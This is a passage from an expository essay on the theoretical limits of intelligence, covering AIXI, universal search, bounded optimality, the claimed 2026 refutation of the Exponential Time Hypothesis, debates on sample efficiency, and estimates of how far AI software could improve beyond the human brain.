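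Achille and Soatto warn that with unlimited compute, learning would become unnecessary, because a solver could find every verifiable answer by brute force. They worry that as models and the compute they use grow, benchmark scores could rise while the insight behind them shrinks. Brute force would be enough in the limit, but each missing bit of knowledge doubles the search, so ten times more compute makes up for only about 3.3 missing bits, and a billion times more makes up for about 30. On problems where useful knowledge amounts to thousands of bits, no computer anyone could build would make that knowledge unnecessary.

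### AIXI, an optimum that ignores computing cost

Universal search needs a problem with an answer to check. *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a definition of the best possible agent in an unknown world. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its world, discards those that conflict with what it has seen, and gives each remaining program *q* a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>. (The weights come from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction.) It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

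$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*<sub>k</sub> is the action at step *k*, *e*<sub>k</sub> is the observation and reward that follow, *r*<sub>k</sub> is the reward alone, and *m* is the agent's last step. The innermost sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given future. Because the maxima and sums alternate, AIXI plans each action assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

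Suppose two programs fit everything AIXI has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times as much weight. In the shorter program's world, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling the right lever gives 0. In the longer program's world, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 10. The expected reward is 8/9 for the left lever and 10/9 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, even though it assigns a higher probability to the shorter program's world.

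Universal AI is the theory built around AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, call it the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. No computer can reach that endpoint, however fast, because calculating AIXI's choice exactly would require knowing which of infinitely many programs ever produce an output. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per decision. It needs roughly *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps per decision, so a limit of 100 bits gives the same factor of 10³⁰ as in universal search.

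AIXI's definition fits on one line, but Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program that a computer could actually run can predict almost as well. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one it predicts, so it gets every bit wrong. The program that generates this sequence is just the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can eventually learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits or more itself.

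Legg also showed that any system of axioms has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, even though such predictors exist. A short learning program can become a complex predictor by reading a lot of data, so a designer doesn't have to write the complexity by hand. The theorem concerns sequences designed to defeat the predictor, and it gives no minimum size for a program that predicts ordinary text or weather well.

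### How much depends on the reference machine

The weights in AIXI depend on program length, and therefore on the reference machine. The choice of machine matters less for prediction as data accumulates, because enough data outweighs any fixed difference in starting weights. It may keep mattering for an agent, because the agent's own actions determine what data it gets.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed reference machines that make AIXI behave very badly. Suppose the shortest programs generate worlds in which an agent gets a small steady reward for staying where it is, and no reward ever again once it moves. AIXI then never moves, so it never learns whether moving would really end its reward. More generally, for any computable way of acting that keeps the expected reward above some small amount, Leike and Hutter can choose a reference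 machine that makes AIXI act that way.

They also examined a weaker standard called Pareto optimality. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard when the comparison covers all computable environments, so it can't be used to distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. AIXI is the best agent only relative to a chosen set of starting weights.

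For a real system, the reference machine acts as prior information. A programming language with a built-in equation solver makes some programs thousands of bits shorter, and each bit saved halves the time universal search takes to find them. Calling a system near-optimal therefore requires specifying the information it started with.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm and Blum's theorem

Universal search can waste time on every problem by the same enormous factor. Hutter (2002) reduced the factor to 5 in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm starts from any program that computes the right answers, however slowly, and looks for faster ones. It does three things side by side:

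- It searches through all possible proofs for ones that show that some program *A* always gives the same answers as the original within a certain time limit.
- It calculates those time limits for the problem at hand.
- It spends most of its time running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For every program *A* with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_A(x)+d_A\,s_A(x)+c_A$$

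where *t*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the proven time limit on problem *x*, *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and *d*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>A</sub> are constants for each program. The factor 5 pays for restarts and for the time spent on searching. If someone gave the algorithm the school method for multiplying numbers, it would eventually find and use much faster methods. It also doesn't need a separate verifier, because the proof guarantees the answer.

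Hutter moved most of the wasted computation into *c*<sub>A</sub>, which doubles with each additional bit of proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. The factor of 5 describes the algorithm's performance only on problems so large that the best program would also take that long. On smaller problems, the algorithm spends nearly all its time searching for proofs.

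Manuel Blum's *speed-up theorem* (1967) shows that some problems have no fastest program. Blum constructed problems where, for every program that solves them, there is a much faster one. For instance, if the first program takes *T* steps, the faster one might take about log₂ *T* on all but finitely many inputs, so 10³⁰ steps would become about 100. There is also a program faster than the second one, and so on without end.

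Blum's theorem doesn't contradict Hutter's result, which covers only programs with proofs and allows a different constant for each of them. Running times on any single input can't keep falling forever, so later programs in Blum's chain gain their advantage only on larger and larger inputs. This makes no difference to a machine with limited memory, which can run only finitely many programs on finitely many inputs, so there is always a best program for it. Blum's problems are also artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to think that multiplication or theorem proving is one of them.

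### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) started from the finite machine in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, which may be impossible if working out that action takes too long. Russell and Subramanian instead defined the optimum as a program:

$$P_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{P\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(P,M,E)$$

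where 𝓛<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, *E* is the range of environments or tasks, and *V* is how well the agent does on average when *M* runs program *P*. This is *bounded optimality*. The time spent thinking counts automatically, because the environment goes on changing while the program runs.

Suppose a machine has to answer each question within ten seconds. It can use a method that takes one second and is right 80% of the time, one that takes nine seconds and is right 95% of the time, or one that takes a minute and is always right. If these were the only methods, the bounded-optimal program would use the nine-second one, and it would be optimal even though it gave wrong answers 5% of the time. On a machine seven times faster, the optimal program would use the method that is always right, because it would finish within the limit.

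The optimum also depends on the tasks. If users only ever asked one question, the best program would print a stored answer. It would need to compute answers only if the range of tasks were broad.

Such a program always exists on a machine with finite memory, but it can be hard to find, because even one kilobyte of memory can hold about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different programs. The definition applies only to the finished program and doesn't count the work of finding it, so a program can be optimal even if its designer needed centuries to find it.

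Exact optimality is also very fragile, since a single wasted instruction can destroy it. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser version, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *P* meets this standard if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that

$$V(P,kM,n)\ge V(Q,M,n)\quad\text{for every program }Q\text{ and all }n>n_0$$

Here *kM* is a machine *k* times faster than *M*, and *V* is now the worst-case result on tasks of complexity *n*. So the faster machine running *P* does at least as well as *M* running the best possible program, provided the tasks are complex enough.

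This looser standard lets designers build good programs out of parts. Suppose a system doesn't know when its user will demand an answer, but it has a method that works well when told its time limit in advance. It can run the method with a limit of one second, then two, then four, and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. If the user interrupts just before the eight-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed, and the system returns the answer from the four-second run. In the worst case, the finished run had a little over a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times faster makes up for not knowing the deadline.

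Asymptotic bounded optimality is close to what "near-optimal" should mean for an AI system, but only with a stated value of *k*. A system that wastes three quarters of its computation can qualify with *k* = 4, but the definition also allows *k* = 10³⁰, a factor of the kind that makes universal search useless. It also allows any *n*₀, so the guarantee might apply only to tasks larger than any that people will ever set.

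### Worst-case hardness after October 2026

Even an optimal program may be slow, because some problems may require a lot of computation. The standard example is *3-SAT*, which has a set of yes-or-no choices and a list of rules, each requiring at least one of up to three conditions to hold. The task is to decide whether any combination of choices satisfies all the rules. Checking one combination is quick, but with 60 choices there are about 10¹⁸ combinations.

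In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for *n* choices and some constant *c* above zero. Researchers used it to argue that hundreds of known algorithms were close to the best possible. It would have set limits that no AI could beat.

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Genewein and colleagues call these "candidate refutations". *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that volunteers had rerun both Lean proofs with independent checkers by 7 November. The companies had not formalised the step from their own models of a computer to a standard one, but outside researchers did so in early November. Impagliazzo, Paturi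 and Ryan Williams of MIT were organising a public review and had not reached a verdict. They still had to agree that the formal definitions match the textbook hypothesis. The same kind of gap between Lean code and written mathematics arose with Navier–Stokes.

Most specialists who have commented seem to accept the result. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis had been refuted. He also pointed to two simpler follow-up proofs by other researchers. Impagliazzo said the result wasn't completely certain, while Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated. The hypothesis is therefore probably false, so arguments about the limits of AI shouldn't rely on it.

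The new algorithms are only barely faster than exponential. Their running time is

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

so the exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*. Without the hidden constant, and with logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 97% of *n* for a million choices. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ choices, it is still about a third of *n*.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Claude, estimates how large a problem must be before the Anthropic algorithm beats the best earlier methods. For counting the solutions of problems with as many rules as choices, an improved version would need about 2⁴²⁰ rules, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, it would need about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion choices. Majdoddin also proved that no method in a class that includes Anthropic's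 can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ choices. These figures use only the main terms of the bounds, and a different method might do better, but for now the refutation makes no difference to any problem that a computer could store.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing the old hypothesis with a weaker one, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It holds that, for any constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length *L*, with rules of any size, in 2 to the power of *L*<sup>1−ε</sup> steps. The new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues show that many limits based on the old hypothesis survive with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, the old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm that colours the *n* points of a network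 with three colours, so that no linked points match, in 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> steps, where *o*(*n*) is anything that grows more slowly than *n*. The replacement still rules out doing so in 2 to the power of *n*<sup>0.99</sup> steps.

Fortnow adds that the new algorithm brings no improvement for two other hard problems, Subset Sum (choosing numbers that add up to a target) and the Travelling Salesman Problem (finding the shortest round trip), because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra choices. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), which says only that the preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis, gives a similar reason why the algorithm may not help with several problems that require a connected solution. Encoding the connections takes about *n* log *n* choices, and at that size the new time bound is no longer below exponential in *n*.

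These hypotheses are unproven, and they concern the worst case as problems grow without limit, so they set no minimum solving time for a particular timetable or circuit. Satisfiability solvers routinely handle practical problems with very many choices, because those problems have structure that the worst cases lack. More intelligence may not help much on a problem without such structure, but a program can still be near-optimal on it. If the best possible program needs a thousand years, one that needs two thousand is within a factor of two of the optimum.

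## How little data a learner can learn from

A learner can run short of data as well as compute. Its *sample efficiency* is how well it performs for the amount of data it has seen, regardless of how much compute it uses. Suppose system A learns to identify birds from 1,000 photographs using 10²⁰ FLOP, and system B reaches the same accuracy from a million photographs using 10¹⁸ FLOP. A is a thousand times more sample-efficient than B but uses a hundred times as much compute. Developers can often make up for having less data by using more compute, for instance by training a larger model or going over the same data several times.

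### The ideal predictor and its error bound

The theory behind AIXI's weights, *Solomonoff induction*, describes how an ideal learner would predict a sequence of bits. The learner considers every source that a program could describe. A source is any rule that gives the probability of the next bit, so a fair coin and a fixed pattern are both sources. Each source ν starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup>, where *K*(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. After each bit, the learner multiplies every source's weight by the probability that the source gave to that bit. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the sources' predictions.

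In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong these predictions can be. If the data come from a computable source μ, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)\approx 0.35\,K(\mu)$$

where *M*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the learner gives to a 1 at step *t*, and μ<sub>t</sub> is the true probability. The proof is short. The true source is one of those in the average, so the learner gives any data at least 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> times the probability that the true source gives them. Over the whole sequence, it can therefore be at most *K*(μ) bits more surprised than someone who knew the source all along. Every inaccurate prediction uses up some of that allowance on average, so the inaccuracies have to die out.

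For a source with a 20-bit description, the total expected squared error is at most about 7, even if the sequence never ends. Over a million predictions, the average is less than 0.00001 per prediction.

Suppose, for example, that only two sources are possible: a fair coin with a 5-bit description and the alternating pattern 010101… with a 10-bit description. The coin starts with 32 times the pattern's weight. Each alternating bit is certain under the pattern but has a probability of one half under the coin, so it halves the coin's relative weight. The two weights are equal after 5 bits, and after 15 the pattern has 1,024 times the coin's weight.

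Learning is this fast only because the prior suits the data. If describing the pattern on the reference machine took 1,000 bits, the learner would need to see 995 alternating bits before it considered the pattern as likely as the competing explanation.

Some things can't be learned from little data under any prior. A telephone number of ten random digits contains about 33 bits. After reading a thousand entries in a directory, the ideal learner would know the format and that the digits are random, but it would still guess each new digit correctly only one time in ten. To learn a million such numbers, it has to see all of the roughly 33 million bits. Much of what people want from a language model is of this kind, including names, dates and the details of particular laws.

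### Counting what a person sees

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* (since retitled *The data black hole at the center of AI*) that today's models learn far less efficiently than people. He estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He called the difference close to a millionfold.

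The ratio depends heavily on what counts as data. This table compares a person with V4.1-Flash and its 45 trillion training tokens.

| What counts | Person | V4.1-Flash | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words up to adulthood | 200 million tokens | 45 trillion tokens | The model, 225,000 times |
| Words and senses, converted to tokens | About 100 billion tokens | 45 trillion tokens | The model, 450 times |
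| Signals from both eyes up to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bits | The person, 13 times |

The figure of 100 billion lies within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions. The last row assumes that each optic nerve has a million fibres that each carry 10 bits a second, a rate based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas. It adds only 20% for the second eye because both eyes see nearly the same scene. It also assumes that each token of text carries 4 bits.

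The last row does not show that people are the less efficient learners. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that most sensory input is predictable, like what someone sees while sitting in a room looking at a screen. Predictable bits teach a learner almost nothing. Blind and deaf people also receive far less sensory data but are not less intelligent in general, and Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

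Evolution may also help explain why people can learn from so little data, since it gave them a head start. The human genome has plenty of room for a good learning method, a set of drives and some useful expectations about the world. But its roughly three billion base pairs hold at most six billion bits, which at 4 bits per token equals the information in 1.5 billion tokens of text. That is far too little to replace trillions of tokens of facts, or to store the weights of a leading model.

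Those expectations help people finish a new game much faster. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple game and versions of it in which objects no longer looked like what they were. When the main visual clues to what was a ladder, a key or a danger were missing, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. People could still use their general sense of space and cause in the harder versions, so the experiment probably understates how much prior knowledge helps.

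The headline 225,000-fold ratio also compares learners that have learned different things, while a fair comparison would hold knowledge and skill fixed. A leading model can answer questions about thousands of subjects in dozens of languages, which no person could do. Since random facts have to be observed, a model that has learned more of them must have been trained on more text, however well it learns.

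### Learning one more skill

Patel's better argument concerns what happens after a model has its general education. A programmer can pick up another language from a book, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring rules for each new skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. Patel also gives the example of driving. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and even if all 16 years of earlier experience count as training, he estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data. (They also have to run on a small computer in the car, which rules out a very large model.)

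One commenter on the essay argued that prediction error is an unfair basis for comparison, because people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token. The commenter thought it would be fairer to test how well each can learn a language from material in front of them. Gwern similarly notes that neural networks do about as well as people or animals in many like-for-like tests. These include tests of learning from about as much text or video as a child gets, and one comparing a neural network's vision with that of chicks raised in virtual reality.

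A trained model can learn an unfamiliar notation from one or two examples in its prompt, but this doesn't change its weights, so the learning is lost when the conversation ends. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares a trained model to a static database for this reason, though the comparison understates a model's ability to apply a rule it has just read. Models are therefore close to people at temporary learning from a prompt, but much further behind at learning lasting skills.

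Perhaps models would close the gap if they were as big as brains. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token. To estimate how much this could save, Patel used the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which gives a model's prediction error as

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

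where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget between size and data in the best way, the size term is β/α times as large as the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the size term would vanish, and the developer could let the data term grow to fill its place. The data needed for the same error would then fall by a factor of

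$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}\approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. Models trained on more data than the law recommends for their size could save more data, because size accounts for more of their error. DeepMind fitted the law to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to brain-sized models is a long extrapolation. Another reader objected that a small fall in prediction error might greatly improve the ability to learn new tasks, but so far this is only a possibility.

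### Training on less data

Internet text has been so plentiful that developers had little reason to use less of it. Recent experiments suggest they could have managed with less.

Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, found pairs of similar documents in a training set and trained a model to write one from the other. They then added new documents written by this model to the original text. Their models had 3 and 6 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion tokens. On question-answering tests, the method achieved up to 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much distinct text. The early part of any such improvement needs much less data than the rest, so 60% of it is equivalent to having less than 12 times as much text.

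In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee and colleagues improved the prior instead. They first trained a model on 160 million tokens describing grids of cells that change according to randomly chosen rules. The model had to infer the rule to predict the next token. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a model first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. The grids contain no facts about the world, so the model must have gained a more general tendency to infer hidden rules.

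Larger savings in data have come from learning a simulator and practising inside it. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised in that simulation. It became the first system to obtain diamonds in the game using recordings alone. Earlier methods used 100 times as much data and did worse. But the practice takes extra compute, and Minecraft is far easier to simulate than an office or a hospital.

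These results all fall far short of the gap in Patel's headline figure. They show that current training wastes some data, but they don't show how a model could learn from as little data as a person does.

As Patel points out, poor sample efficiency may not hold AI back much where data are plentiful, because a company can spread the cost of training over all its users. It matters more for rare or new tasks. He says the companies plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers find a better way to learn. A reader called this circular because it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning, but an inefficient search can find an efficient method, as evolution did. The plan could still fail if this kind of research depends on experience that the models can't get in bulk.

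### Chollet's conversion ratio

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of it with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a stated range of tasks. Without the terms that weight different tasks and courses of training, his measure is

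$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of }\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. A system scores well if it handles unfamiliar tasks with little experience and little built-in knowledge of them.

Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it.

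A learner that is already near the bound can make only marginal gains. One that achieves 90% of the best possible ratio can improve by at most another 11%, while one at 1% could improve a hundredfold. Nobody has measured how close today's learners are to the bound, so we don't know whether future gains will be marginal.

Towell understands Chollet to think that people are already close to ideal at learning from little data, and cites their score of about 85% on Chollet's ARC puzzles at a time when AI systems scored much lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, but it trained on vastly more data than people learn from, so its score isn't evidence of human-like efficiency. Neither score shows how few examples an ideal learner would need.

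Chollet's earlier examples suggest that people are far from optimal on some tasks. In 2019 he noted that people can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. He described human intelligence as highly specialised and saw no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper limit. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also question whether human intelligence is truly general.

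The best reply to Chollet is that the bound depends on the tasks and the prior, so a mind can be near the bound on the problems its ancestors faced but far from it on others. Towell supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. But that average gives every problem equal weight, and most possible problems have no pattern, so the theorem doesn't show how well people do in a world with regular laws.

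Towell's argument about working memory is stronger. People can consider only about seven items at once, and writing 500 variables in a notebook doesn't let anyone see how they all interact. He gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on how thousands of parts affect each other. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures, so it isn't an example of sample efficiency, but it shows that an AI system can far exceed people in useful ways without a better conversion ratio. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, which a single ratio would hide.

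Small gains in learning can also have large effects. A reasoner that draws the right conclusion 99% of the time at each step completes a chain of 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

### Physics from three frames

Chollet expects little room for improvement near the top, while Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) thinks even the best human scientists are nowhere near it. His *That Alien Message* imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One day, stars begin to brighten or dim in sequence, one per second, each change giving one bit. Within hours, people suspect that the bits form a picture. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, and the next picture comes ten years later.

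Between pictures, the whole civilisation works on the data. Its physicists guess from the first picture that they are looking at a universe with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The second shows how objects move, and the third shows how their motion changes. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

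The computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that too many theories fit a few frames. An apple that speeds up as it falls is consistent with Newton's gravity, but also with a camera on an accelerating spaceship or a rule that everything moves downwards. Newton's theory looks like one of the more complicated explanations, because it requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture. The gravity between two falling apples is too weak to see, since even a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Watching for longer adds little, because frame 2,001 is largely predictable from the first 2,000. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from careful measurements, such as that of a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

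Solomonoff induction helps clarify what is right in each position. It assigns some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so an ideal reasoner using it would already be considering general relativity. It is harder to say how many frames the reasoner would need before the theory had enough weight to affect its predictions.

Suppose a program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than one in which objects just accelerate downwards. It then starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight, and it has to predict the data better by 1,000 bits before the two have equal weight. Three frames of video can contain millions of bits, but they contribute nothing towards those 1,000 if both programs predict them equally well. Yudkowsky himself states the underlying limit, that each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability.

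The error bound therefore supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. It shows that an ideal reasoner would soon predict well in a world with simple laws, probably from far less data than human scientists used. But the bound limits only prediction errors, and a wrong theory can predict how apples fall almost perfectly. It also limits only the total error, so some mistakes may come much later, when the reasoner first sees a case where the theories make different predictions. So it doesn't imply that three frames are enough to identify the law of gravity. On this point titotal has the better case, although he argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's wording requires.

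The bound also ignores computation. Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a version limited to 1,000-bit programs would be as impractical as universal search. The theoretical limit Yudkowsky describes assumes infinite computing power, and he would bet that even a superintelligence won't come close to it. His fictional civilisation is a more realistic case, because it spends decades studying a few million bits and already knows a lot of mathematics.

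In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky answers the objection about rival theories with an imaginary Earth where physicists reach general relativity only after a long series of experiments. They insist that nobody could have found it from Mercury's orbit alone, because many makeshift theories also fit the orbit. Yet Einstein found it without most of those experiments. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, treats his discovery as a problem for the view that creativity is a form of data compression, because there was so little data to compress. But Einstein also had two centuries of physics after Newton, Riemann's geometry and the well-tested fact that all objects fall at the same rate. That knowledge came from many people's observations and work, and it greatly reduced the number of theories he had to consider.

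## Estimates of how far the limits lie

Neither universal search nor Solomonoff induction gives a figure for how far today's systems are from the best possible ones. To estimate this, researchers often start with the human brain, because it learns well from little data and they can roughly estimate how much computation it does. They compare AI with the brain and the brain with the limit, and express each gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of the numbers behind these estimates are guesses.

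### From the first AI researcher to the brain

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how much better software could get after AI can do all the work of AI research. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper defines the starting point as when a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. "Software" means everything that improves AI apart from more compute, including training data and algorithms.

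They estimate that learning over a human lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. They then assume that developers will need 10²⁸ FLOP to train the first AI that can automate AI research, and that this AI will work about as well per FLOP as a human expert. Its training would then be 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, less efficient than human learning. To allow for uncertainty in both numbers, they widen this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

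Davidson and Houlden call this a "very toy calculation". Nobody has built the AI in question, and 10²⁸ FLOP is about 2,500 times the compute in V4.1-Flash's main training run. Forethought's earlier *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes 10²⁹ FLOP for a future GPT-6, which makes the gap five orders of magnitude instead of four.

As with the comparison of words read, the like-for-like gap is probably smaller than either figure, because the model would know far more subjects than any one person and evolution had already shaped the brain before it began learning.

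### Seven ways to improve on the brain

The brain isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven reasons why a system could learn more than a brain does from the same amount of computation. The last column of this table separates what is based on measurement from what is a guess.

| Source of improvement | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | A measured number of synapses, combined with a scaling law for language models |
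| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | A rough count of study hours |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | The constraints are known, but their cost is a guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | Variation is measurable, but the factor is a guess |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | Guess |

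The factor for relevance accounts for the fact that someone training to be an AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on it, and spent some of their education on poetry and history. The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and synapses that each adjust using only nearby information, whereas a training algorithm for a neural network can adjust every weight according to the error in the final output. But computer chips have their own constraints, and the brain's hardware and software evolved together.

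Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives

$$10\times3^6\approx 7\times10^3,\qquad 10^5\times10\times300\times100\times10\times30\times10\approx 9\times10^{13}$$

or about 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some of the factors count the same gain twice, so they reduced it to 10. For example, replacing a dull history lesson with an excellent one on machine learning improves both relevance and quality. Better data may also reduce the amount a learner needs.

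The cut from 14 to 10 was based on judgement rather than calculation. The low end stayed at 4, although double counting would affect it too. Cutting it in the same proportion would give about 3.

The two parts add up to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude between the first automated AI researcher and the limit. Davidson and Houlden describe this as 6 to 16 years of progress, because *effective compute* has recently grown about tenfold a year. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would give the same result if software stayed at a fixed standard. But they attribute half of that growth to extra compute, so software improving alone at its recent rate would take 12 to 32 years to cover the same distance.

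Progress could also stop well short of the limit. In their model, at the median setting, doubling all the research effort so far initially makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. Each further doubling brings a smaller gain, and the gain reaches zero at the limit. Even when AI systems do the research, progress begins to slow after about a sixth of the distance to the limit, or less than two of the eleven orders of magnitude. The model's shape is an assumption, and the returns could fall much sooner or much later.

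### The brain as an undertrained language model

The first factor has by far the widest range. It comes from the Chinchilla study, which found that a language model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each second of 30 years as a data point, about 10⁹ in all. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain should have seen two million times more data. A smaller network trained on more data could do equally well with much less training compute. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

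A rough version of the calculation shows why this shouldn't be taken literally. With DeepMind's published constants (*A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7), the Chinchilla formula predicts that the brain would have an error of 1.24 from lack of data and only 0.007 from lack of size. The network that reaches the same total error with the least compute has about 250 million parameters and trains on about 8 billion data points. Training it takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 80,000 times less than 10²⁴. But this network would be slightly smaller than the chess network that plays without search, and no language model of that size comes close to a person's general abilities.

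The formula describes how well models predict text, which is measured in tokens, and it is not obvious how many data points a second of experience should count as. Counting ten instead of one would reduce the saving from 80,000-fold to about 1,200-fold. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different law, but they still think it probably has too little data for its size, because no animal lives long enough to study for thousands of years. That is a reasonable argument for some gain, but not for any particular number. The other six factors alone multiply to between about 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

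### More from the same compute, or the same from less

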